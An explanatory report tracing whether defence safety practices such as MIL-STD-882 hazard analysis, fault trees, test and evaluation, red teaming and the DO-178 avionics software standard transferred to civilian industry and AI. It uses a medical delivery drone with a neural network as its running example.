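# Do safety practices developed under defence contracts transfer to civilian AI?

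## What is a defence safety practice, and what counts as transfer?

A defence safety practice is a routine for finding a machine's dangers before it enters service, which an armed force either carries out itself or demands of its suppliers. Armed forces buy machines that can kill their operators, and they have developed these routines over several decades. Engineers list the ways a missile could go off by accident, test pilots look for an aircraft's limits, and friendly attackers try to break into a network before an enemy does. Civil aviation, car-making and medicine have similar routines, some of them military in origin, and companies that build AI systems have begun to borrow from all of these fields. How much of that borrowing comes from defence is a historical question, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as a transfer.

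### The basic terms

A small drone that carries blood and medicines to a field clinic can illustrate all the terms. A camera feeds images to a neural network, the network picks out trees, masts and power lines, and the flight software steers around them. The network learned to recognise power lines by training on labelled pictures, not from rules that someone wrote. This makes it a learning-enabled component, which is a part of the system whose behaviour comes from data.

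Assurance means justified confidence that the drone will behave acceptably, and also the work that produces the evidence for it. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, attach two conditions. The confidence holds only while the system operates within its defined scope, and somebody has to maintain it through the system's whole life. A drone with good evidence behind it for daylight flights over farmland has none for a city at night. (Most of these authors work in the AI office of the Pentagon, the US Department of Defense, which since 2025 also calls itself the Department of War.)

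Verification is checking that the drone meets its written specification. If the specification calls for spotting a power line at 40 metres on 99 passes out of 100, engineers fly or simulate the passes and count how often the drone spots the line. Validation is checking that the drone does what its users need under real conditions. The drone could meet its specification and still be useless to the clinic, for example because whoever wrote the specification didn't consider wires coated in ice.

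Learned components make that gap wider. The National Academies' *Definitions and Perspectives* (2023), a chapter of a study for the US Air Force, says training data should be both sound and complete. The data are sound if each picture is a legitimate example of what the camera might record, and complete if the pictures together cover everything it might record. The study's committee thought completeness much harder to achieve, because nobody can photograph events that have not happened yet.

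Test and evaluation (T&E) means collecting evidence about how a system performs and judging whether it is fit for use. People in the field combine it with verification and validation under the name TEVV. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes the two phases the US Air Force has traditionally used. In developmental testing, engineers check a system against the contract's technical requirements. In operational testing, representative users try to do the actual job with it. Federal law, as published by govinfo, specifies realistic combat conditions and "typical military users" for this second phase. If the system were a drone for a clinic, the clinic's own medics would fly it, in the rain, with the training medics normally get. A system that failed operational testing went back to developmental testing. The National Academies committee found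 no clear line between the phases for AI, because a model needs retraining and retesting after it enters service.

Hazard analysis is the systematic study of how a system could cause harm, and how likely and severe that harm would be. The Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977), an edition of the Pentagon's system-safety standard MIL-STD-882, treats fuel as a hazard only when it is in the wrong place. Similarly, a drone flying toward a power line that its network has failed to recognise is a hazard, but the power line alone is not. The crash is the mishap, and the risk combines how bad the crash would be with how probable it is. Analysts start while competing designs are still on paper, then work through the subsystems, the whole system, and its operation and maintenance.

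A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the drone, the top claim might be that it can fly safely between two named clinics in daylight. Smaller claims would support that one, such as that the network detects wires and that a fixed minimum altitude clears most wires when the network misses one. Each smaller claim would have its own test results or analysis.

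Red teaming means having a group act as an adversary to find weaknesses in a plan, organisation or system. For example, a red team might paste a printed pattern on a mast so that a machine's neural network classifies the mast as open sky. Kapusta and colleagues point out that existing reviews can easily miss this sort of attack. Penetration testers look for familiar software flaws and a safety board checks that the mechanical parts are reliable, so both can approve a machine that a patterned sticker could crash.

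### How a contract makes a practice binding

*MIL-STD-882E* (Walker, 2012), a conference briefing on that year's edition of the Pentagon's safety standard, explained that a supplier had to follow the standard only if the contract named it. Policy told every programme manager to use the standard's method, but no rule required contracts to include the standard. Even when a contract did name it, only the definitions and general requirements applied automatically. Another 25 tasks, including a hazard-tracking system and a hazard analysis of several systems working together, were optional, and staff had to justify the cost of each. One of Walker's suggestions was to have bidders price the tasks separately and then decide which to include. Two contractors could therefore both truthfully claim to follow the standard after doing very different amounts of work.

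The statement of work, the part of a contract that sets out what the supplier must do, usually cites the standard. A separate list names the documents the supplier must hand over. Under the standard's 1977 edition, if the Department of Defense wanted a safety plan, the supplier submitted one with its bid, the two sides negotiated it, and the approved plan became an attachment to the contract. From then on, a supplier that omitted a hazard analysis had failed to deliver a contract item, much as if it had omitted a physical part.

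Acceptance comes next. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 46.1* (2026) defines it as the act by which an authorised official takes ownership of goods for the government. The government normally checks quality before acceptance and rejects goods that do not conform. If the contract includes an acceptance test, say fifty flights through a course strung with wires, a drone that fails remains the supplier's responsibility. For commercial products, however, the government relies on the supplier's existing quality system, according to SamSearch's *FAR 46.102* (2026), a plain-English summary of the rule. This exception matters more than it used to because most of the AI models that armed forces now buy began as commercial products.

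Accepting the goods is separate from accepting the risk. Some risk always remains, and Pentagon policy requires an official at a fixed level to accept it formally. A programme manager may accept low and medium risks, while serious ones go to a more senior executive, according to a briefing published by the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA, 2015). A representative of the users must formally agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk, so the people who will fly and repair the machine can block the decision. On major programmes, the Pentagon's independent test office must also report to Congress and the defence secretary before production exceeds a low initial rate, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Test and Evaluation Guide* (DAU, 2016).

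Policy changes can also remove requirements from defence contracts. AFACPO's *New Defense Acquisition Memorandums Address Industrial Base Reform, Cost Transparency* (2026) reports that on 14 September 2026 the Deputy Secretary of War ordered cuts to acquisition requirements that lack a clear basis in statute or regulation. Many of the changes still need follow-on rules, so their effect on safety work is not yet clear.

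A company selling the same drone to civilian hospitals faces other pressures. A regulator may have to certify the design before it flies. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, use the example of type certification, in which the US aviation regulator approves a particular aircraft design if it meets particular airworthiness requirements. If someone is hurt, a court deciding liability asks whether the maker took reasonable care. An insurer can raise the premium or refuse cover. A firm may ignore voluntary standards, such as the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), until a customer or regulator asks for them.

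The main difference between defence and civilian work is the buyer's power over the supplier. The Pentagon is often the only customer for what it orders, so it can require evidence of safety and cover that work in the price. A hospital choosing a drone from a catalogue has no such leverage. A practice that moves to civilian use therefore needs something else to make suppliers follow it.

### Four things that can move separately

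Disputes about transfer often run together things that can travel apart. It helps to split them:

1. The vocabulary. A firm calls a document a "safety case" or an exercise "red teaming".
2. The technique. Its engineers carry out the work that the word stands for, step by step.
3. The requirement. A law, regulator or customer leaves the firm no choice about doing it.
4. The independent check. Someone outside the development team examines the result and can delay release.

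This split was devised for this report to sort the evidence and doesn't come from a standard or an earlier author. The list runs roughly from easiest to hardest to adopt. Anyone can adopt a word in an afternoon, but a company that gives an outsider the power to delay a launch loses money and control.

Khlaaf and West, both of the AI Now Institute, argue that AI laboratories have adopted safety terms without the techniques they describe. Their main example is Google DeepMind's safety framework, which describes a robustness target "based on a safety case". Traditionally, society or a regulator first decides how much risk is tolerable, and the safety case is then an argument that a particular system stays within that limit in a particular setting. They make a similar complaint about red teaming, which in cybersecurity tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to a staged attack, but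 in AI has come to mean probing a model for harmful outputs. Their comparison of definitions establishes that the terms have changed meaning, but not whether the laboratories' versions catch fewer dangers. Khlaaf and West also concede that systematic safety thinking can improve evaluations of what a model is able to do.

In face recognition, more than the terminology transferred. Evaluations of face-recognition algorithms began in the early 1990s, with data and test protocols from an Army programme called FERET. As the National Academies recounts, they grew into the vendor tests that NIST, a civilian agency, still runs, with over 300 companies and other bodies taking part. The testing technique and the use of an outside tester both transferred, but the power to delay release did not, because NIST measures products and does not license them.

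### Judging a claim of transfer

A good claim of transfer needs evidence of a defence origin, a documented route, and civilian use today. The evidence for the face-recognition tests is reasonably good on all three. The evidence for red teaming is less complete. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming (2025)* traces the practice from military war games through cybersecurity to AI, and adds that when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few people in AI had heard of it unless they had worked in the military or in security. This makes it plausible that people brought the practice with them when they moved into AI. But this history is only an outline, without the particular people, manuals or contracts that would document the route.

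Similarity between a defence practice and a civilian one is weak evidence of transfer, because two industries that both suffer crashes may each start listing what can break without having heard of the other. Showing that one inherited the practice from the other takes a documented link, such as a citation, a shared committee, a contract or an engineer who changed jobs.

Even a practice's origin can be unclear. Khlaaf and West credit the first formal risk-analysis frameworks to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later tried to commercialise nuclear electricity at Atomics International. Despite Starr's work on the bomb, the risks in question were largely those that a power station poses to the public, so it seems safer to call the origin mixed than to classify it as defence or civilian.

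Practices also travel from civilian life into defence. Kapusta and colleagues take their definition of a hazard, with a small change, from MIL-STD-882, but their definition of an AI system comes from NIST. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance (2025)* applies a car-safety standard to military systems, on the grounds that the Pentagon's own standard, MIL-STD-882E, gives little detail on how to match countermeasures to levels of risk. The Pentagon has also looked for a civilian standard to replace its own. According to a presentation published by NDIA (2023), its reviewers identified 31 non-government standards as candidates and set ten elements that a replacement had to contain, including formal acceptance of risk. The National Academies found that commercial firms were ahead of the Air Force in AI testing and urged the Air Force to learn from them. So if an AI company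 and an armed force test a model in the same way, one can't assume that the company learned the method from the military.

Successful transfers are more likely to be remembered than failed ones. Ting (2012), in a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, observed that the computer and the internet are famous conversions of defence work, but that such conversions are not commonplace. The bias must be even stronger for safety practices, because nobody writes the history of a hazard-tracking form that no civilian firm adopted. A list of known transfers, however long, therefore doesn't show how likely a practice is to transfer.

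### Technology spreads differently from practice

Scholars of military technology have faced the same problem with hardware. They call a military technology that later gains civilian uses a spin-off, and the standard starting point is *Beyond Spinoff* (Alic, Branscomb, Carter and colleagues, 1992). The book sided neither with critics such as Seymour Melman, who held that military spending drained the civilian economy, nor with defenders of that spending, who pointed to the spin-offs. A contemporary review in The American Prospect quotes its judgement that "very few technologies proceeded effortlessly from defense conception to commercial application". The Pentagon had often deliberately paid for the costly early years of a technology until commercial markets took over.

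The book also explained why transfer was hard. According to the summary in *The Diffusion of Military Technology* (Schmid, 2017), it described the civilian and military sectors as two linked but largely distinct systems. Civilian products last from one to a handful of years and are built to suit customers, whereas military products last decades and are built to meet set requirements. Secrecy, export controls and intellectual property rules keep knowledge inside the military system, and very high performance demands make its products too expensive for civilian buyers. *Dual Use Technology* (Bailey, 1993), an Air Force colonel's review of the policy, similarly concluded that little transfer had happened without substantial human effort.

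Schmid noticed that nearly all of this rested on case studies, and tested it using patents from organisations that serve defence and the later patents that cite them. After accounting for other known influences, Schmid found no statistically significant difference between the rates at which military and civilian technologies spread. Defence and civilian manufacturing may also have been less separate than people thought. Kelley and Watkins surveyed 973 American plants in machining-heavy industries in 1991 and found that almost half did some defence work.

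It is unclear how much of this applies to safety practice. Congress evidently saw standards and processes as close to products, since by Bailey's account its 1992 definition of "dual-use" covered all three. But patents are a poor guide to whether safety practices transfer, because nobody patents a practice such as asking a user's consent before accepting a risk. The shared plants are better evidence, but they show only that transfer was possible. An engineer who learned hazard analysis on an army order could use it on a civilian one the next week, but the manager could also decide not to use it because the civilian customer wasn't paying for it.

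The incentives also differ. A firm adopts a military chip because it makes a better product, whereas a hazard analysis costs money now and its benefit is accidents that don't happen, which are hard to count. On the other hand, secrecy is less of an obstacle, since anyone can read a published safety standard and use its method without a licence. If that reasoning is right, vocabulary and technique should spread from defence to civilian industry fairly easily, while requirements and independent checks should appear there mainly where a regulator or a powerful customer has set up its own.

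## Did hazard analysis from missile programmes reach civilian industry?

One technique, fault tree analysis, clearly reached civilian industry. It works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories devised it for the US Air Force's Minuteman missile in about 1961, Boeing was using it on airliners by about 1966, and nuclear engineers adopted it in the early 1970s. The contractual system around it, in which the customer demands the analysis and a named official accepts the remaining risk, spread much less widely.

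### A method made for Minuteman

In the 1950s the Air Force mostly learned about safety by flying a machine, investigating the crash, fixing the cause and flying again, which engineers call fly-fix-fly. *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2003) reports that this worked badly for missiles. Within 18 months of the Atlas F entering service, four of the 71 missiles had blown up in their silos during tests. In one silo, a missile fell the last five feet while being lowered, because the lift's designers had planned only for raising a fuelled missile to fire it. Correcting the whole system would have cost so much that the military retired it and brought Minuteman forward.

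The Minuteman missile also carried the risk of a launch that nobody had ordered. *Fault Tree Analysis* (Ericson, 2000) credits H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell Laboratories with developing the method to study this risk. The laboratory reported on Minuteman's launch controls in September 1962, and an Air Force contract soon made the method compulsory. Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*, from about 1963, cites a letter contract that required fault trees for both an inadvertent launch and a "faulty launch", in which an authorised missile drops an armed warhead outside the permitted area.

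Seven contractors each analysed their own equipment, and their engineers met every month. An integrating contractor merged the results into a single analysis and updated it for the Air Force every quarter. The engineers calculated the chance of an inadvertent launch at one site and multiplied it by 50 to cover a squadron. Their definition of a fault excluded human intervention, so the final figure covered only the equipment.

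### How a fault tree works

The Bell study, part of which Boeing reprinted, explains the method with a domestic hot-water tank. The analyst starts with the event to prevent, a ruptured tank, and asks what must happen to cause it. The heater must stay on, and the pressure-relief valve must fail to open. Both are necessary, so the analyst joins them with an AND gate. The heater stays on if the temperature sensor fails, the controller fails, or the gas valve sticks open. Any one of these is enough, so the analyst joins them with an OR gate. The analyst repeats this for each cause until every branch ends in a part whose failure rate is known.

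The tree is useful even without numbers. It shows that the tank bursts if the relief valve fails along with the sensor, the controller, or the gas valve. These three pairs are the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that cause the burst. The relief valve is in all three, so it deserves the most attention.

The analyst adds probabilities at OR gates, which is accurate enough when they are small, and multiplies them at AND gates. If the heating controls and the relief valve each have a 0.001 probability of failing in a given year, the chance that both fail is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.

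That multiplication is correct only if the two failures are independent. Suppose 5% of each safeguard's failures have a cause that disables both, such as limescale that coats the sensor and clogs the valve. The shared cause contributes 0.05 × 0.001, or 0.00005. Separate failures add 0.00095 × 0.00095, or about 0.0000009. The total is roughly 0.00005, about fifty times the original estimate. Nearly all of the risk comes from limescale, so a water softener would help the owner more than a second relief valve.

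The Minuteman engineers knew about this problem. Boeing's plan includes a proof that when the same failure appears in two branches under an AND gate, multiplying probabilities up the tree always underestimates the risk. Take three independent failures, A, B and C, each with probability 0.001. One safeguard fails if A or B happens, and the other fails if A and C both happen. Multiplication gives 0.002 × 0.000001, or two in a billion. But both safeguards fail whenever A and C both happen, so the true probability is one in a million, 500 times higher. Under the plan, analysts had to simplify the logic before calculating or treat the repeated failure as certain in all but one place, which overstates the risk. Neither method accounts for a shared cause that is missing from the tree.

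Shared causes matter a lot for trained models. Suppose the medical drone from the previous section carried two copies of its network, each of which misses one power line in a thousand. Multiplying the two rates would suggest that both miss the same line one time in a million. But identical copies normally give the same answer to the same picture, so the shared fraction is close to 100% and both miss the line about one time in a thousand. Giving each copy its own camera would help with a dirty lens, but probably not with an ice-coated wire unlike anything in the training pictures. A radar would help more, because it tends to fail for different reasons. Two different models trained on the same pictures probably fall somewhere in between, and engineers can find out where only by testing both on the same cases.

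### Airliners, then reactors

Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety* replaced a guide of the same title from January 1966. It names Bell Laboratories as the source of the method and Minuteman as its first success. It also says that Boeing had since adapted the method for aircraft and used it on its supersonic transport and other airliners. This is very direct evidence of transfer, because a single company carried the technique from its missile work to its civilian work and recorded doing so. The guide presents fault trees as a tool Boeing had chosen, whereas the Minuteman contract required them.

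Adapting the method took some work because failure rates change during a flight. An engine, for example, is more likely to fail at full power than at idle. A tree with 200 gates can also have millions of paths to the accident, too many to calculate one by one. Boeing's engineers had a computer generate random failures instead, but a one-in-100,000 event would have needed about 275 hours of computing. They cut this to 17 minutes by making failures artificially common and then correcting the count, a technique called importance sampling.

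The guide's worked example is a loss of steering as an imaginary airliner takes off. The simulation identified several weak points, including loose parts that could jam the linkage to the rudder pedals. After five design changes, one of which was a cover for that linkage, the estimated rate of steering loss fell from 12 to about 4 per 100 million flight hours. The example shows how designers could use the method, but it doesn't show that the method prevented real accidents. As evidence of real benefit, Boeing cites the Air Force's rating of Minuteman as its safest intercontinental missile. But Minuteman burned solid fuel, which removed many of the dangers of the liquid-fuelled Atlas, so fault trees can't be the only reason for that rating.

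By then, engineers outside the missile programme could learn the method. Ericson dates the first technical papers on it to a June 1965 conference in Seattle. The University of Washington started a short course in system safety analysis the same year, according to the Air Force Safety Agency's *Air Force System Safety Handbook* (2000).

In nuclear power, the turning point was a meeting in March 1972. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then oversaw American reactors, had recruited Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to estimate the chance of a major accident. Rasmussen proposed combining fault trees with more powerful computers and the growing record of how reactor parts performed (Nuclear News, 2021). The resulting Reactor Safety Study, published in 1975 by the commission's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, acknowledges that many of its methods were based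 on ones developed by the Department of Defense and NASA.

The reactor study's accident probabilities proved harder to defend than its use of fault trees. According to the NRC's history, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), the team greatly improved on earlier fault trees but had too little data for firm results. Its summary nevertheless presented very low accident probabilities with great confidence. Critics attacked the calculations so vigorously that the NRC set up an outside review in 1977. Fault trees remained in use, and the NRC published a handbook on them in 1981. One of the handbook's four authors was David Haasl, the Boeing engineer who, by Ericson's account, had recognised the method's value for system safety in 1963. The link between missile programmes and nuclear power is therefore supported by both a written acknowledgement and Haasl's work in both fields.

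Nuclear engineers were trying to estimate accident probabilities long before defence work gave them a better tool, the fault tree. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* traces this effort to the early Cold War and the government's reactors at Hanford, which made plutonium for bombs. A guide that two engineering societies prepared for the NRC credits F. R. Farmer with introducing, in the early 1960s, the idea of judging reactor safety by the reliability of the protective equipment.

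### Each industry kept its own system

Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, describes a broader history in which civil aviation, nuclear power, the chemical industry and defence developed their approaches to safety in parallel after the Second World War, mostly because they had different problems to solve. This suggests that the civilian industries did not simply learn safety from defence.

In civil aviation, engineers give each component a reliability target so that the whole aircraft meets the regulator's limit (about one failure per billion flight hours for the worst kinds). The industry also still learns from crashes, which works because airliner designs change slowly. Nuclear licensing relies on several barriers between the fuel and the public. Engineers treat failures of these barriers as independent because the barriers work on different physical principles. Leveson points out that replacing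 physical devices with software undermines this assumption, much as a second copy of a network adds little protection to a drone.

In the chemical industry, much of the pressure for safety came from insurers, and engineers there call safety work "loss prevention". They developed their own techniques, including HAZOP, in which a team goes through a plant's design asking what would happen if, say, a flow stopped or reversed. Ericson dates the industry's adoption of fault trees to the 1980s, when it already had its own codes and standards.

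NASA adopted more of the military system than these industries did. After a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, the agency had General Electric and others draw up safety policies, and built a programme that Leveson describes as largely patterned on those of the Air Force and the Pentagon. Many of the same companies and engineers worked on both military and NASA projects. Leveson explains the borrowing by the similarity between missiles and spacecraft, which are both complex, full of unproven technology and hard to test. NASA, like the Pentagon, could also make safety work a condition of its contracts.

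Even here, the influence ran both ways. NASA's new head of safety, Jerome Lederer, had led the Flight Safety Foundation, and an engineer may have first used the term "system safety" at one of the foundation's seminars in 1954. The Air Force's own handbook traces the idea further back, to papers that Amos Wood and William Stieglitz presented to an aeronautical society in 1946. Both urged manufacturers to design safety in from the start, several years before the Air Force's intercontinental missile projects of the 1950s.

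The history of failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) is less clear. FMEA works in the opposite direction from a fault tree. The engineer takes one part at a time, lists the ways it can fail and traces the effects upwards. Histories usually trace the method to a US military procedure of 1949, MIL-P-1629. Military use was certainly early, because the Minuteman plan required each contractor to supply a failure mode analysis as supporting data. But a written procedure doesn't prove that the armed forces invented the method, and the idea of listing the ways a part can break is obvious enough that several industries could have had it independently.

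### The standard that made the analysis compulsory

Fault trees were one technique within a larger set of contract requirements that became the Pentagon's system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882. The Air Force's missile organisation issued the first version of those requirements in April 1962. That autumn, the director of the Minuteman programme made system safety a contract deliverable, for the first time according to the Air Force handbook.

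| Year | Document | Main change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1962 | BSD Exhibit 62-41 | Hazard classes and a safety plan, for ballistic missiles only |
| 1963 | MIL-S-38130 | Extended to aircraft, spacecraft and electronics |
| 1966 | MIL-S-38130A | Added an early study of hazards, and covered upgrades to existing systems |
| 1969 | MIL-STD-882 | Covered all the armed services and a system's whole life |
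| 1977 | 882A | Added probability levels and acceptance of risk |
| 1984 | 882B | Split the work into separate tasks and covered software in some detail |
| 1993 | 882C | Combined the hardware and software analyses |
| 2000 | 882D | Removed the detailed tasks |
| 2012 | 882E | Restored the tasks |
| 2023 | 882E, Change 1 | Added harm to civilians in military operations |

The standard rates each hazard by severity and probability. In the 1977 edition, the Department of Defense set four levels of severity: catastrophic (death or loss of the system), critical (severe injury or major damage), marginal (minor injury or damage) and negligible. Probability ran from A, "frequent", to F, "impossible", with separate descriptions for one item and for a whole fleet. A "remote" hazard was one that a single item could be assumed never to meet but that was still possible somewhere in the fleet, a difference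 that matters for any product sold in large numbers.

Later editions attached example figures to these words, and "improbable" came to mean less than one in a million. McAllister and Turner, an Air Force official and a Raytheon engineer, explain in their 2005 briefing *Evolution of MIL-STD-882E* that a committee chose that number. The scale had too few levels to go down by a factor of ten each time, so the committee jumped from one in a thousand to one in a million, a figure that came from munitions work and seemed unapproachable. Another field that adopts the scale is therefore adopting a convention, not a measured limit of what people will tolerate.

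The ratings also determine how senior an official must be to accept the remaining risk. According to a briefing published by NDIA, Pentagon policy requires the programme manager to document that acceptance before exposing people, equipment or the environment to the hazard. At one test complex, a supplement that the Air Force issued in May 2026 requires the responsible squadron commander or director to approve even low risks, and calls for a review every three years or whenever someone modifies the system.

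MIL-STD-882 nearly disappeared in the 1990s, when the Pentagon moved from military specifications to commercial ones. Leveson writes that the defence secretary abolished all the military ones in 1994, but according to the Air Force handbook, programme managers could still require MIL-STD-882, though they generally needed a waiver. The 2000 edition specified what contractors had to achieve and let them choose the method. Five years later, McAllister and Turner concluded, "We overdid it". The foreword to the 2012 edition lists the tasks that the Pentagon brought back.

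GEIA-STD-0010, a civilian counterpart to the military standard, adopted its hazard analysis technique but not the obligations that went with it. The steps in the two standards are similar, and a panel of the trade association GEIA had coordinated drafts of the military standard in 2005. Hales (2023) reports in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* that GEIA-STD-0010 was the only outside standard that Pentagon reviewers considered a possible replacement for their own. They rejected it in 2022, partly because its wording was not contractually binding and it didn't require anyone to approve a risk before people were exposed to it.

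### Hazards without a broken part

The military standard, MIL-STD-882E, contains no guidance on AI or machine learning, according to slides NDIA published in 2023. In October 2024, DeLuca and Vega reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that a Pentagon working group had found 62 gaps of all kinds in the standard and was weighing whether to revise it, cancel it or adopt a civilian one. The Air Force supplement of May 2026 still refers to 882E. A contract that cites the standard therefore requires a drone maker to analyse hazards, but the standard offers little help with the drone's neural network.

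Fault trees don't suit such a network well, because they work best when accidents begin with something breaking. Leveson stresses that serious accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification. The lift in the Atlas silo is an example, because its designers had planned for the wrong job.

Leveson later developed a method for such hazards, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). It is civilian university work, but it builds on a principle developed in defence. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent, then draw the system as controllers and the things they control, including people and organisations. For each command, they ask whether harm could follow if the controller doesn't give it, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it too early or too late, or stops it too soon. Finally, they look for reasons a controller might do any of these, such as an inaccurate model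 of the situation.

One command to examine on the medical drone is "climb", which the flight software might not give because the network has reported an icy wire as open sky. The camera, network and software could all be working as built, and the causes would then be the choice of training pictures and the lack of a second source of information. A fault tree can include "network misses wire" as a basic event, but somebody then has to supply its probability, which depends on how often ice forms along that route. STPA avoids this problem because it doesn't calculate probabilities, but a supplier working to MIL-STD-882 would still have to estimate how likely the crash is before an official could accept the risk.

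## Did avionics software standards come from the military?

DO-178, the main avionics software standard, came from two civil bodies in the early 1980s. Regulators use it to judge software on airliners, and armed forces adopted it later. Military standards may have influenced its text, but no good source shows that they did. A separate line of military software standards contributed to civilian ones, though it mostly deals with how to organise a software project.

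### Two civil committees

According to Aviation Today (2005), software reached aircraft in the 1970s, and by the end of the decade regulators needed guidance, acceptable to the industry, for judging whether it was safe to fly. In May 1980 RTCA, an American association of aviation companies and government bodies, set up a committee to write this guidance. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, already had a working group and by October was ready to publish its own document. EUROCAE held it back so that the two could agree on a common text, which RTCA published as DO-178 in January 1982. RTCA's *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification* (1992), the third edition of DO-178, includes this history in an appendix.

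The first edition of DO-178 sorted software into three tiers and asked manufacturers to meet its intent, without setting specific objectives. The second, DO-178A (1985), had stricter requirements, but many companies new to avionics did not know how to satisfy them. Elliott (2011) recounts in *Object-oriented Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, a set of Boeing slides, that whole projects failed because the manufacturer and regulator had understood the text differently. DO-178B (1992) was a complete rewrite. DO-178C, finished at the end of 2011, kept most of DO-178B and added supplements on newer methods, such as mathematical proofs about code.

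DOD-STD-2167, the Pentagon's software development standard and the obvious candidate for a military ancestor, came too late to influence the first edition of DO-178. The original version, *Defense System Software Development*, dates from June 1985, more than three years after DO-178. The standard is better known in its 1988 revision, DOD-STD-2167A. However, the 1985 version replaced an earlier Navy standard, so the civil committee could have consulted military documents.

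Engineers who certified civil avionics knew about military specifications. *Validation of Digital Systems in Avionics and Flight Control Applications* (Hitt, Webb and colleagues, 1983), a handbook for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lists dozens of them as applicable documents, including MIL-S-52779 on software quality assurance. It also lists DO-178 and the nuclear regulator's handbook on fault trees. This is good evidence that the FAA's guidance borrowed from the military, but it doesn't show whether DO-178 did too.

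The best opportunity for military influence came with DO-178B. RTCA told the committee to examine existing industry and government standards and adapt them where relevant, and 2167A was in force by then. Yet the appendix reports comparisons only with an international guideline on software quality and a draft standard for industrial safety systems. The membership list has more than 200 names, mostly from manufacturers and civil regulators, with one person from the US Army and one from the British Ministry of Defence. Leveson, the safety engineer whose history of the field the previous section drew on, was also a member. Any of these people could have brought in ideas from defence work, but without minutes or a citation showing that they did, the origin of DO-178 is best described as civil.

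Some projects used both standards. *Safety and commercial realities in an avionics application* (Kesseler and van de Sluis, 1998) describes a cockpit display unit that the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR was developing for a commercial aircraft. Certification required DO-178B, which deliberately leaves the sequence of work to the developer, so the customer prescribed the sequence in 2167A. The military standard entered this civil project because a customer demanded it, much as the Air Force had demanded fault trees for Minuteman.

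### From the aircraft down to the code

Under DO-178B, engineers first ask what would happen to the aircraft if a function stopped, gave a wrong output or acted when it shouldn't. They set the software's level by the worst result it could contribute to. The examples in the table are mostly Elliott's, and the counts of objectives come from *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, a 2011 study by Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International.

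| Level | Worst failure | Example | Tolerable rate per flight hour | Objectives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Catastrophic | Fuel system starves the engines | 1 in a billion | 66 |
| B | Hazardous | A few people suffer serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million | 65 |
| C | Major | Fire-suppression gas enters the cabin when there is no fire | 1 in 100,000 | 57 |
| D | Minor | Crew has to change route because a navigation database is unavailable | More often than level C | 28 |
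| E | No effect | Fault that affects neither the aircraft nor the crew's workload | No limit | None |

The objectives cover how to develop and check the software. Developers must write plans, review the requirements, and keep records linking each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. Some objectives require someone other than the developer to do the checking, and higher levels have more of these objectives.

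One device can contain software of several levels if its designers keep the parts from interfering with each other. The Dutch display unit handled about 100 flight parameters. Pitch, roll and heading were level A, because a pilot flying in cloud depends on them, while the flight plan was level D.

The checks also apply to tools. Before the NLR team relied on a commercial program to check its code, it examined the program and found that the supplier did not track versions properly, although hundreds of customers had bought the program over at least five years.

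DO-178B is a voluntary standard that the FAA accepts as one way to get software approved. A manufacturer may propose another way that satisfies the intent of the standard's objectives, but Rushby points out that this is difficult in practice because the document rarely states that intent. Manufacturers therefore have a strong reason to follow the standard as written, and because they need the FAA to approve the aircraft, the standard has much of the force of a requirement.

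### Where one in a billion comes from

The strictest limit in the table applies to each kind of catastrophic failure separately, not to the aircraft as a whole. Rushby gives two ways to derive that limit.

The first starts with a hypothetical fleet of 100 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours in all. Each aircraft has 10 systems, and each system can fail catastrophically in 10 ways, so there are 100 kinds of catastrophic failure. If each kind occurred once in a billion hours, the expected number of catastrophes over the life of the fleet would be 10,000,000 × 100 ÷ 1,000,000,000, or one. That is roughly the most that regulators allow, since they say no such failure should be expected in the whole life of all the aircraft of a type.

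The second derivation uses the accident record. The generation of airliners before software became common had about one serious accident per million flight hours. Failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. Dividing that rate among the same 100 kinds of failure gives one per billion flight hours for each kind.

The assumptions are now dated because manufacturers build some types in the thousands. A fleet of 5,000 flying the same hours would average about 50 catastrophes if every kind of failure occurred at its maximum allowed rate. Regulators have kept the figure anyway, as an aid to engineering judgement. Like the one-in-a-million threshold in the Pentagon's MIL-STD-882, it is partly a convention, but it is based on the safety record of civil airliners and has no obvious origin in weapons work.

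### Testing a decision with four cases

The one objective that applies to level A and not to level B is a test of the software's logic called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). An example of such logic is the rule for opening an airliner's ground spoilers, the wing panels that destroy lift after landing so that the aircraft's weight settles on the wheels and the brakes can grip. In simplified form, the Airbus A320 of the early 1990s opened them if the left and right main wheels both carried weight, or if the wheels were spinning fast enough. In symbols, the rule is "(A and B) or C".

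Three conditions that can each be true or false give eight combinations, as NASA's software handbook notes. MC/DC doesn't require all eight. It requires tests in which each condition changes the result while the other conditions stay the same, and four tests are enough for that:

| Test | A: weight on left wheels | B: weight on right wheels | C: wheels spinning | Spoilers open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
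| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

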